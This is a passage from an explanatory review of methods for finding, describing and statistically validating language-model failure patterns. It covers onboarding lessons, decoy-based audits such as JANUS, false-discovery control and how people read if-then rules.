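| The passage also contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of that type | 88% |

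Distractors lowered accuracy only from 80% to 79%. When the model chose an answer of the right type, that answer was usually correct. The rule "if the passage contains a distractor, the model tends to be wrong" would therefore be false.

Distractors could still have caused the errors that did occur. Wu and colleagues used Errudite to replace each of the 192 wrong answers in the passages with a meaningless symbol and ran the model again. It now gave the correct answer in 48% of cases, a different wrong answer (almost always another distractor) in 29%, and the same stretch of text, including the symbol, in 23%. This test gives better evidence about causes than a count of matching words. The 48% may still exaggerate the role of distractors, because removing the model's preferred answer makes any remaining answer, including the correct one, more likely to be chosen.

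The query language can also split a familiar rule into narrower ones. Wu and colleagues compared two models that answer questions about pictures, one with an extra component for counting. On questions with "how many" followed by a noun, the component raised accuracy from 38% to 49%. When an adjective came next, as in "how many brownish", the improvement was only 3%. The first group was 14 times as large, so a single figure for all "how many" questions would have hidden the weaker result.

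Writing rules also reveals when people interpret the same description differently. The researchers who built BiDAF had sorted 50 of its errors by hand and called one group "imprecise answer boundaries". Wu and colleagues asked their ten participants, all of whom had built similar models, to write a query for this group. On average, the participants rated how accurately they had captured its meaning at 4.8 out of 5, yet their queries matched from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at either end, while another required a high overlap with the words of the correct answer, wherever in the passage they came from.

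## Failure patterns taught to users of language models

Most of the conditions so far have been tests that a program can run, such as "contains the word island", but many weaknesses have no such test. In one problem from MathCAMPS, a collection of school maths problems, a truck driver adds 21/36 of a gallon of gas to a tank and then another 26/42 of a gallon, and the solver has to find the total. A problem that needs the same skill might be about ribbon or pizza and share no useful word with the first. The phrase "adding fractions with different denominators" fits both, but a person or another model has to judge whether it fits a new problem.

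Phrases like this suit language model users who have neither a marked dataset nor a query tool. If they learn where the model tends to fail, they may stop relying on it there. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built and tested IntegrAI, a system for teaching such rules. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe a model's weak areas themselves, and only half did so accurately. IntegrAI therefore writes the descriptions automatically.

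### Regions, descriptions and lessons

IntegrAI searches for regions of the data where people should change how much they rely on a model. It needs a record of what people answer alone and of when they accept the model's answer. It turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for examples with similar meanings. An example with embedding e and model output a belongs to a region if

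‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ,

where c is the region's centre, γ is its radius and w sets how much each number counts towards the distance.

Each region comes with advice either to use the model's answer or to ignore it. The search adjusts c, γ and w to increase the gain, which is the number of errors people would avoid by following the advice instead of their usual habits. Suppose people usually ignore the model on 50 images and get 15 wrong, while the model gets 8 wrong. The advice to use the model then has a gain of 7. The search penalises regions that are very small or very large, and regions where the advice is wrong for too many examples. It adds regions one at a time and counts only the gain that earlier regions don't already provide.

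A language model then describes each region in words:

1. It reads 15 random examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes them.
2. The program finds the outside example most similar to this sentence and the inside example least similar to it.
3. The language model gets these two counterexamples as well and writes a new sentence. The program can repeat the last two steps several times.

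One region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first description didn't mention the absence of cars, because the image captions covered only what was present. After a counterexample from a busy city street, the description became "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

In each lesson, a person answers an example from a region and learns whether they and the model were right. They then see the region's description, the advice, more examples, and the accuracy of people and of the model there. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

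### Better results on images but not on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads with help from an image model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The figures are the shares of final answers that were correct.

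| | Road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with model and advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the images by 5.4 points (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple comparisons) but made no difference on the exam questions. On-screen advice without lessons may have lowered accuracy on the exam questions, though the corrected p-value for that drop was 0.10.

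It is doubtful that the rules themselves produced the gain on images. One of the ten descriptions was of city streets and highways "with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. The researchers also tested whether IntegrAI found the right regions for simulated people and models with known strengths and weaknesses. On the road images, its regions scored 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Another group of participants, who practised on examples from a different method's regions and got feedback but no descriptions, reached 80.4%. The difference of 2.2 points from the full lessons has a standard error of about 1.9, so practice with feedback could explain much of the improvement.

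The descriptions for the exam questions were clearer, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", yet those lessons didn't help. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the model answered so much better than the participants did. The model also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which sometimes expressed uncertainty, so people already had a warning.

### Whether there was anything to teach

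Stringham and colleagues looked for the reason at each stage of the process, first checking whether the model's errors formed patterns. They measured each group of questions by its error share and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. An error ratio of r corresponds to an error rate of r / (1 + r). Their cutoff for a group worth teaching was a ratio of 0.5, at which the model gets one question in three wrong.

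They used labels that people had already given to the questions. MathCAMPS sorts 4,900 problems by 49 school standards, such as "Solve linear equations in one variable", and MMLU sorts its questions by subject.

| Model and data | Groups at the cutoff | Their combined error share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 (all subjects) | 100% |
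| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their error rates are not evidence about current models. The figures show that the models of the time had failure patterns that could be taught. But a user who learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would still have had no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors. And since every mathematics subject in MMLU passed the cutoff, "don't use GPT-3.5-turbo for mathematics" would have been enough to replace all five rules.

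The error ratio also has no finite value for a group with no right answers, whereas the error rate is 100%. Stringham and colleagues left out one school standard with 0% accuracy because it was an outlier, though users would have needed a warning about that standard most.

### Recovering the known patterns

Since these patterns were known, the researchers could test whether automatic methods would find them from the model's errors. They compared four:

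- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions that the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 gives it both wrongly and correctly answered questions, asks for differences, and checks each proposal on further examples.
- IntegrAI, in a version that needs no data about people, finds regions with many errors and describes them as before.
- Mapper graphs divide the embeddings into small overlapping clusters. The program merges neighbouring clusters while this raises error ratio times error share, and GPT-4o describes the result.

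Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). For example, "requires addition of fractions" got a 3 against a standard that covers all four operations with fractions. The researchers judged that a description rated 4 is usually good enough to teach, while one rated 3 often omits something important and can mislead. A method's score is the average of the highest ratings its descriptions got for each known pattern.

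| Method | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | – | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

The simplest method did best overall. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, so poor descriptions may be one reason the original lessons failed. The high scores on MMLU mathematics are weaker evidence because every subject there counted as a failure pattern. A method could score well by listing the subjects without finding any difference between right and wrong answers.

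The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, which are extra descriptions that match nothing. o3-mini compared the wording of two descriptions rather than the questions they pick out. Its ratings agreed closely with a person's, but that person also compared wording.

### Predicting failures instead of answering questions

Stringham and colleagues also object to judging the lessons by the accuracy of a person and a model together, because someone may correctly expect the model to fail and still be unable to answer the question. The figures above support this objection. At a ratio of 0.5, the model is right on two thirds of a group's questions, while people working alone answered 53% of the exam questions correctly. A person who followed the warning would on average do worse, unless they knew the subject well or could look up the answer.

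The researchers therefore measured whether people could predict when the model would fail. Twenty participants read 20 MMLU questions and marked whether they would use the model for each one, would not, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and marked the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, with a p-value of 0.0009 and a large effect size of 0.88. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points on average, and those with it gained 11.

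This is decent evidence that the participants learned something, but no group marked the questions twice without lessons. Also, the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. In a pilot with six paid online workers, the researchers trusted only two to have understood the task.

Part of the gain may come from the design of the test. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the correct answer was that no description applied. Accuracy on these rose from 0% to 63%, but before the lessons nobody had any descriptions to compare the questions with. If these five were among the 20 questions, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points, which is most of the improvement.

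### Whether an example fits a phrase

Results for individual topics suggest that people can apply a phrase too broadly. Accuracy at predicting failure rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, which one description mentioned. It fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios, which no description mentioned. Participants predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. Stringham and colleagues suspect that participants counted these as "questions related to sociology", which the lessons had presented as a strength of the model. The rule about sociology could have caused these mistakes even if it was correct.

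A phrase can cover examples that no list of words would catch, but its statistics then depend on who applies it. Suppose someone rewords the invented Rule A from "contains 'how many'" to "asks the reader to count something". One judge accepts only the 100 "how many" questions, of which the model gets 36 wrong. A second judge also accepts 60 questions such as "Is there more than one dog?", of which the model gets 6 wrong. The error rate is 36% for the first judge and 26% (42 of 160) for the second, and neither has misread the phrase. The ten Errudite users, all specialists, differed this much when they turned one description of BiDAF's errors into queries.

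Using one language model to sort every example makes the count repeatable. But readers may still sort new examples differently, so the error rate they learn may be for a somewhat different slice from the one they have in mind. The labels can also depend on which model assigns them. In *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026), a second language model relabeled groups of failures, and the two models disagreed mainly about whether a group showed faulty reasoning or missing knowledge. A user would need to know which it was, since looking up a fact helps only when knowledge is missing.

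Another option is to define a slice by examples. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that picks comments from a dataset on toxic language, asks an annotator whether each belongs to the slice, and trains a classifier on the answers. With a few hundred answers, the classifier could recognise slices about women or Christians with high accuracy. For slices based on reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", a simple classifier had barely improved after nearly 1,000. A small neural network did best on "disagree", with 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers. A slice whose description is vague to people seems to be hard to define with examples as well.

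### Comparing two models word by word

Plain-language descriptions can also compare two models. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for contexts in which one language model predicts the next word better than another, meaning that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually follows.

For each of about 80 million words, their program combines an embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network used to find features in GPT-2, then learns 3,000 features from the combined data. The program takes up to 50 words that activate each feature most strongly and keeps the features where the two models differ clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what the words have in common and checks the description in a second pass. The researchers corrected or discarded bad descriptions by hand.

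The table shows three of the results for Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and its chat version. Consistency is the rule's precision, the share of examples where the better model really did better.

| Context | Better model | Median difference in probability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Were" in hypothetical statements, usually after "if you" | Chat | 0.14 | 76% |
| Exclamation marks after emotional statements | Chat | 0.10 | 86% |
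| Double commas between dates and personal details in parish registers | Original | 0.72 | 100% |

The chat version was much worse at predicting text overall, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9. That single score does not show that 17 of the 26 features favoured the chat version, many of them to do with dialogue and common turns of phrase.

The consistency figures are probably too high. The probabilities helped determine which words activated a feature, so the program tended to pick examples where the models differed in the expected direction. The researchers then removed examples that didn't fit the description. A fairer test would collect every "if you were" in new text and count how often the chat version did better. Repeating the training with different random starting numbers also gives a partly different list of features.

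Tjuatja and Neubig tested some findings on new text. They picked eight features about specific strings and had the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, another open model, write 500 texts each. Six of the eight strings were significantly more common in the texts of the model that had predicted them better. Anyone who counts commas or tabs will get the same answer, but the test would be much harder to repeat for another of their features, "Words related to influence, vulnerability, persuasiveness, and power in conflict".

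### When the model is replaced

A failure pattern describes one model, and users often get a new model without choosing it. At the same cutoff on the same problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five patterns and GPT-4o had one. Both are now far behind newer models. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, which scored between 83.6% and 92.5% on a sample of MMLU questions. GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 69% in the 2023 study.

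Users who follow an outdated warning can give up many right answers to avoid a few wrong ones. Suppose a model gets a third of fraction problems wrong, and users learn not to use it for them. They give up two right answers for each wrong one they avoid. If the next model gets 5% wrong and they keep the habit, they give up 19 right answers for each wrong one.

New models can also be worse at some things. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on DROP, a set of questions about short passages that often require counting or arithmetic. The two differed by only 0.7 points overall, but GPT-5.4 was 12.5 points better at extracting locations and 41.2 points worse at calculations with large numbers. A 41.2-point drop is what 7 questions out of 17 would give, so it may rest on very few questions and be partly due to chance. A user who had learned GPT-5.2's weaknesses would have had no reason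 to expect this drop.

In the TIDE method, a language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the tested models' answers, and proposes several ways to divide the questions into groups. It then sorts the questions under each proposal. The program keeps the division that best groups questions with similar scores and shows differences between models, then repeats the process within each group. Accuracy in the weak groups was 13.6 points below the overall figure with the full method, but only 1.5 points below when the researchers chose at random among the same proposals. Language models can therefore easily generate plausible descriptions, but most of the information about weaknesses comes from checking those descriptions against results.

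Because the if-parts don't mention any model, an engineer can keep them and recalculate the error rates when a new model arrives. This updates the old warnings, but a new weakness may cut across all the existing groups. Saban does not claim that groups built from older, smaller models would suit much stronger ones without being rebuilt. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new test questions instead of relying on a fixed set, and divides its effort between looking for new kinds of failure and exploring those already found. Engineers can automate both kinds of update, but users who learned the old list would need new lessons. Neither teaching experiment tested whether people give up a rule once it stops being true.

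## Testing whether an error rule is real: the JANUS audit

A program that compares many rules tends to rank lucky ones at the top. In the invented example, a model gets 12% of 1,000 questions wrong. Suppose a program tries 200 separate conditions that each match 100 of the questions and are unrelated to the errors. The highest error rate among the 200 slices would typically be about 21%. On new questions, that slice's error rate would fall back to about 12%, because only luck had raised it.

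Rules that describe a real weakness also tend to look stronger than they are. A search is more likely to pick a rule when luck has raised its measured error rate than when luck has lowered it. The same data then both choose the rule and measure it, so the luck stays in the reported figure. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns programs that test many changes to a language model and keep the best, gives a formula for the average exaggeration:

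(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the top candidate typically lies above the average. For 20 candidates with normally distributed effects, κ is about 1.87. If the measured error-rate differences have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of their variance is luck, the top rule will be about 19 points above the average, with about 9 of those points due to luck.

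Slice Finder limits false alarms with α-investing, while iSEA doesn't correct its p-values for the number of rules it tries. *Decoy-Calibrated Failure Audits for Language Models* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents another approach, JANUS, which is a procedure for deciding which proposed rules are worth reporting, not for finding them.

### Decoys and a holdout set

JANUS works as follows:

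1. The auditor fixes the list of candidate rules before calculating any error rates. Most are single conditions, but the list can include combinations.
2. The program splits the examples at random into a discovery set and a holdout set of about the same size. It drops rules that have too few examples inside or outside their slices.
3. It calculates each rule's error-rate difference in the discovery set. Repantis and colleagues call this difference "lift", though it is a subtraction and not a ratio.
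4. It makes decoys by taking real rules and shuffling which examples they match. If a rule matches 30% of the examples, its decoy matches a random 30%.
5. It finds the lowest threshold that many real rules but few decoys pass.
6. It checks the rules above the threshold on the holdout set. It confirms a rule if the difference there has the same direction as before and is at least 10 points.

To set the threshold τ, the program counts the real rules, R(τ), and the decoys, D(τ), whose differences are at least that large in either direction. With L real rules and K decoys in total, it estimates the share of false discoveries among the rules that pass as

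(L / K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ)).

Suppose there are 40 real rules and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 15 points, 12 real rules and 20 decoys pass. There are five times as many decoys as real rules, so 20 passing decoys correspond to 4 real rules passing by chance. The estimated share of passing rules that are due to chance is therefore 4 / 12, or 33%. At 25 points, 8 real rules and 3 decoys pass, so the estimated share is 0.6 / 8, or 7.5%. JANUS accepts up to 10%, so it would reject the 15-point threshold and accept the 25-point one.

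This estimate has no mathematical guarantee. A stricter version adds 1 to the expected number of lucky rules, but it requires at least ten real rules to pass, even if no decoy does. Repantis and colleagues considered this too strict for short lists.

Overlapping rules can also distort the estimate. Suppose ten rules match nearly the same questions. If one shows a large difference by chance, the other nine will too, and R(τ) will jump by ten. The program shuffles each decoy separately, so the decoys don't rise together. The estimated share of false discoveries would then be low even though all ten rules were due to the same chance result.

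### A planted weakness

Repantis and colleagues first tested whether JANUS could find a weakness they had built into a set of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in 2025, had to find renewal codes in packets of linked tables. In half of the questions, one table linked each project directly to its code. In the other half, the model had to follow a longer chain from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary and finally to the code.

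The researchers also varied four other properties. Some questions were indirect, giving a staff badge number instead of the project's name. Some packets contained other people with the same name, had the necessary rows near the end of each table, or presented the tables as running text.

The model got 58 of the 160 questions wrong. JANUS confirmed six of the ten candidate rules.

| Conditions | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Difference in discovery set | Difference in holdout set |
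|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, shared names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, shared names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Necessary rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The long-chain rule has an error share of 90%, since its slice contains 52 of the 58 errors. In many of these errors, the model started correctly but stopped too early. For example, when asked for the renewal code of one project, it gave the code of the project's vendor.

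Five of the six rules reflect this one difficulty. JANUS compares each slice with everything outside it, including all the short-chain questions, so a rule can pass because of the long chain alone. Two of the combinations have lower error rates than the long-chain rule, so their extra conditions made the rule worse. The model was wrong on 72.5% of the indirect long-chain questions and, by subtraction, on 57.5% of the direct ones. Indirect questions may have made long chains harder, but there were only 40 of each kind, so the difference could easily be chance.

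A further test could remove such rules. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, recommend checking whether each added condition strengthens a pattern. In their example, being male, having prostate cancer and having a "G" in one's name occur together more often than they would if being male were unrelated to the other two, but the "G" is irrelevant to this association.

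The sixth rule is that the model made fewer errors when the necessary rows were near the end of the tables. Repantis and colleagues don't conclude that late placement helps in general, but in this dataset it made a large difference for long chains. SliceLine, given the same conditions, found that the model was wrong on 35 of the 40 long-chain questions (88%) whose necessary rows were not near the end. That leaves 17 errors among the 40 with late rows, or about 43%. SliceLine's rule describes the weakness more sharply than any that JANUS confirmed. JANUS could not report it because this combination was evidently not on its list.

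The researchers also repeated the analysis with 200 random splits. JANUS confirmed the long-chain rule every time, but the three least stable rules passed in only 66% to 72% of the splits. Whether such rules appear in a report therefore depends partly on the random split.

### Two benchmarks with no confirmed rules

Repantis and colleagues then tested the same model on two public benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents. The candidate rules used properties such as the number of reasoning steps, the length of the text and the type of question.

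| Dataset | Questions | Error rate | Candidate rules for JANUS | Error rates in SliceLine's top slices | Rules confirmed by JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 36% | 10 | 88–95% | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 44% | 7 | 55–57% | 0 |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 51% | 41 | 85–93% | 0 |

A simplified version of JANUS tested 34 candidate rules on LongBench v2, and 20 had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. But 5% of the decoys had differences above 32 points, and only one candidate exceeded that threshold. Its difference shrank from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set. Even if all 34 candidates were worthless, we would expect one or two to pass the threshold by chance.

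Real effects also shrink. For the six rules about linked tables, the average difference fell from 46 points in the discovery set to 34 in the holdout set.

The holdout check would be too lenient by itself. Suppose a holdout set has 60 questions, the model gets 30 wrong, and a rule with no real effect matches half of the questions. By the normal approximation, the rule would show a difference of at least 10 points in the required direction about 22% of the time. The decoy threshold therefore has to remove most of the rules that look good by chance before JANUS applies the holdout check.

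JANUS tested a different set of rules from SliceLine's, so the results don't show that SliceLine's slices were false. The LongBench v2 slice with a 93% error rate combined three conditions. A MuSiQue slice with a 55% error rate included a condition that JANUS had excluded because 141 of the 150 questions met it. SliceLine also chose and measured its slices on the same data. A fairer comparison would run SliceLine on one half of the questions and measure its slices on the other half.

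### Permutation tests and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction

A permutation test, a standard statistical method, is another way to decide which rules to report. It keeps a rule's slice fixed and shuffles which answers count as wrong, thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the error-rate difference is at least as large as the real one.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction then adjusts for the number of rules. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

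pᵢ ≤ i × α / m,

where i is the p-value's position in the list and α is the acceptable average share of false discoveries. It accepts that rule and all those before it. Suppose an auditor tests ten rules with α = 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.021 and 0.038, with the rest above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so all four pass. The Bonferroni correction would hold every rule to 0.01 and accept only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, and Hämäläinen and Webb describe a stricter version that works with any dependence.

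Repantis and colleagues compared JANUS with the standard method, permutation tests with this correction. The standard method was as good as JANUS at finding real differences and reported fewer false ones. The researchers had chosen decoys partly because the correction requires valid p-values, and an error-rate difference is not a p-value. This is a weak reason, because shuffling can turn the difference into one.

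JANUS uses the same threshold for rare and common conditions, which is probably a disadvantage because rare conditions can pass it by luck more easily. In a discovery set of 80 questions with a 36% error rate, the chance difference in error rate between matching and non-matching questions has a standard deviation of about 11 points for a condition that matches 40 questions and about 18 points for one that matches 8. A permutation test accounts for this by comparing each rule with shuffles for a slice of the same size.

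Splitting the data can also make real rules harder to find. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, hid one real rule in each of 100 artificial tables with 2,000 records. The rule matched 400 records, and its then-part held for 60% of them instead of the usual 50%. With the chance of any false report limited to 5%, a permutation method found the rule in almost every table and the Bonferroni correction found it in 44. A holdout method found it less often than either, because each half of the data contained only half of the matching records, but it also produced the fewest false reports. When the then-part held for 70% of the matching records, all the methods found the rule, and at 55% none did.

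### Real differences that the audit misses

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. In simulations, JANUS had little power to detect true error-rate differences of 5 to 15 points. Reaching 80% power required a true difference of roughly 36 to 47 points.

The holdout check is one reason. Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for how many holdout examples a rule needs to pass it. With δ for the true difference, c for the required difference, π for the slice's coverage and p₀ for the error rate outside it, the number is

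z² / (δ − c)² × [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π)],

where z = 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. The table applies this to a rule that covers 20% of the examples, with an error rate of 30% outside its slice and a required difference of 10 points.

| True difference | Holdout examples needed | Of these, in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | about 2,600 | about 520 |
| 15 points | about 425 | about 85 |
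| 20 points | about 107 | about 21 |

The holdout sets in the JANUS experiments had only 60 to 80 examples, but more data would not help every rule pass. A rule with a true difference of exactly 10 points will pass about half the time however large the holdout set is, and a rule with a smaller difference becomes less likely to pass as the set grows. These figures leave out the decoy threshold, which a rule has to pass first.

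The empty results for MuSiQue and LongBench v2 therefore don't show that the model's errors were random. If the model was wrong on 60% of one kind of question and 40% of the rest, JANUS would probably have missed that difference. The errors could also depend on a property that nobody put on the list.

### How much support a rule needs

The number of examples a rule needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. Very few may be enough to show that a slice is unusual, but five can be too few. Liu and colleagues calculate that if half of 1,000 records belong to a class and a rule matches five records, all in that class, the p-value is 0.062. No rule that matches five or fewer records could therefore reach the 5% level in that dataset. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) extends this reasoning by calculating how extreme a group's outcomes must be, given its size, to count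 as evidence of bias.

A slice of wrong answers is stronger evidence for a rule when errors are rarer overall. In the invented example with a 12% error rate, a slice of two questions that are both wrong has a p-value of about 0.014. But if the auditor tests 100 rules and uses the Bonferroni correction, each rule needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. The smallest slice that can reach this has four questions, all answered wrong. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that the auditor can leave out of the count any rule that covers too few questions to reach the required level even if every answer is wrong, which makes the correction less severe for the other rules.

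Estimating how often the model fails takes far more data. To measure an error rate of about 36% to within 10 points with 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly 90 examples in the slice. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 350. If the auditor chose the rule by searching, these should be holdout examples. Getting 90 of them takes a holdout set of about 900 for Rule A, which covers 10% of the invented questions, and about 4,500 for a rule that covers 2%.

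As with the COMPAS subgroup, a group's error rate can be based on far fewer examples than the group contains. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tested whether a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos treated languages differently. Of 790 clips, 74 had no clearly detected language, but only 12 of those were harmless, so the group's false-positive rate was based on those 12. The classifier wrongly flagged two of them, or 17%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 45%. It wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless English clips, or 9%.

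The test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. For an 80% chance, the true gap would have to be 36 to 41 points. Subasi and Chudziak therefore also examined an earlier step, where they could use all 790 clips. The system cut long texts before classifying them, and the typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip. This difference was statistically significant, though it doesn't show that the cut changed any decisions. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the group sizes an audit needs to be likely to detect a problem.

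A strong rule that covers many answers can hold almost perfectly on new questions. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), an automatic search found that a model was wrong in 97% of its 200 answers longer than 1,018 tokens. On separate questions, it was wrong in 99.6% of 243 such answers. Nearly all of these answers were exactly 1,024 tokens long, so the model had probably reached a length limit before finishing.

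### Testing patterns with new questions

An auditor who can keep asking the model new questions doesn't have to divide up a fixed dataset. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one AI model looks for patterns in another's behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the searching model itself decided which patterns were real, between about 40% and nearly 100% of its discoveries were false, depending on the method.

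The researchers then reserved half of the questions for testing the proposed patterns. This lowered the share of false discoveries to around the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

The paper's own method, DISCO, tests each pattern in batches. It converts each batch's p-value into an e-value, κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose in advance, and then multiplies the e-values together. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and three such batches give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The product is like the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting that the pattern is real. If there is no pattern, the gambler can't expect to make a profit.

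The basic procedure reports k of K tested patterns at a false-discovery limit of α only if each of the k has an e-value of at least K / (kα). With 20 patterns and a limit of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, but five discoveries need only 40 each. Earlier methods require the auditor to set a maximum K in advance, so an auditor who allows for 100 patterns but tests only 20 needs e-values five times as high. DISCO uses the number of patterns actually tested. To keep its guarantee valid, the standard version gives the model that picks the next pattern only a rough category for the evidence so far.

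Across five tasks with text and images, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same 10% limit. Madras and colleagues tested each discovery again with 100 new queries to decide whether it was true. They caution that a pattern may still depend on how the prompts were written, so one that holds for one way of asking for recipes might disappear when users phrase the request differently.

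## How people read rules and their statistics

A rule that passes a holdout check can still mislead people who misapply it or misread its figures. Most of the systems described so far rest on the assumption that shorter rules are easier to understand, which is why iSEA lists rules with at most two conditions and MUSE's score penalises length. Many also display figures such as support beside each rule, on the assumption that readers will use them. Experiments with readers only partly back the first assumption, and they back the second even less.

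### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people applying sets of if-then rules. The rules covered the food or medicine imaginary aliens needed, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants picked something the rules allowed, checked a suggestion against them, or worked out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the answer.

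The researchers varied the rules in several ways, such as adding new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur throughout a rule set. The table shows how much each change added to the average time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (range: 2 to 10) | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each then-part (2 or 5) | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
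| One more new concept (1 to 5) | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming and defining concepts separately instead of writing them out | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition (2 to 5) | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. The study's design may explain part of this gap, because readers needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Repetition had no significant effect, so there seems to be little reason for MUSE to penalise features that appear in both an outer rule and its inner rules. According to the published table, the effect of extra lines was significant only for medicine after correction for multiple tests. The paper's text names food instead, apparently by mistake.

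None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and people made many more mistakes in pilot studies with time pressure. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 recruits. The results therefore describe careful people who could already apply such rules.

The main experiments didn't vary the number of conditions in the if-part, because people could scan conditions quickly. The experiments therefore can't show how much a third or fourth condition would slow down a reader of iSEA's list.

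Surprisingly, people were faster when a concept was written out in full each time than when it had a name and a definition. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports a later experiment in which people saw two flowers, mushrooms or cacti with an explanation of why each belonged to a class, then classified six new examples without explanations. Merging alternatives into one condition, such as "water or mud", raised accuracy, and leaving out irrelevant conditions shortened answer times.

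The merged conditions may have helped because they contained more information. Someone who learns that a flower grows in water can't know that mud would also count unless the explanation mentions it. In the alien experiment, the rules were complete with or without a separate definition, so adding one only gave readers another thing to look up.

### Easy to apply or easy to believe

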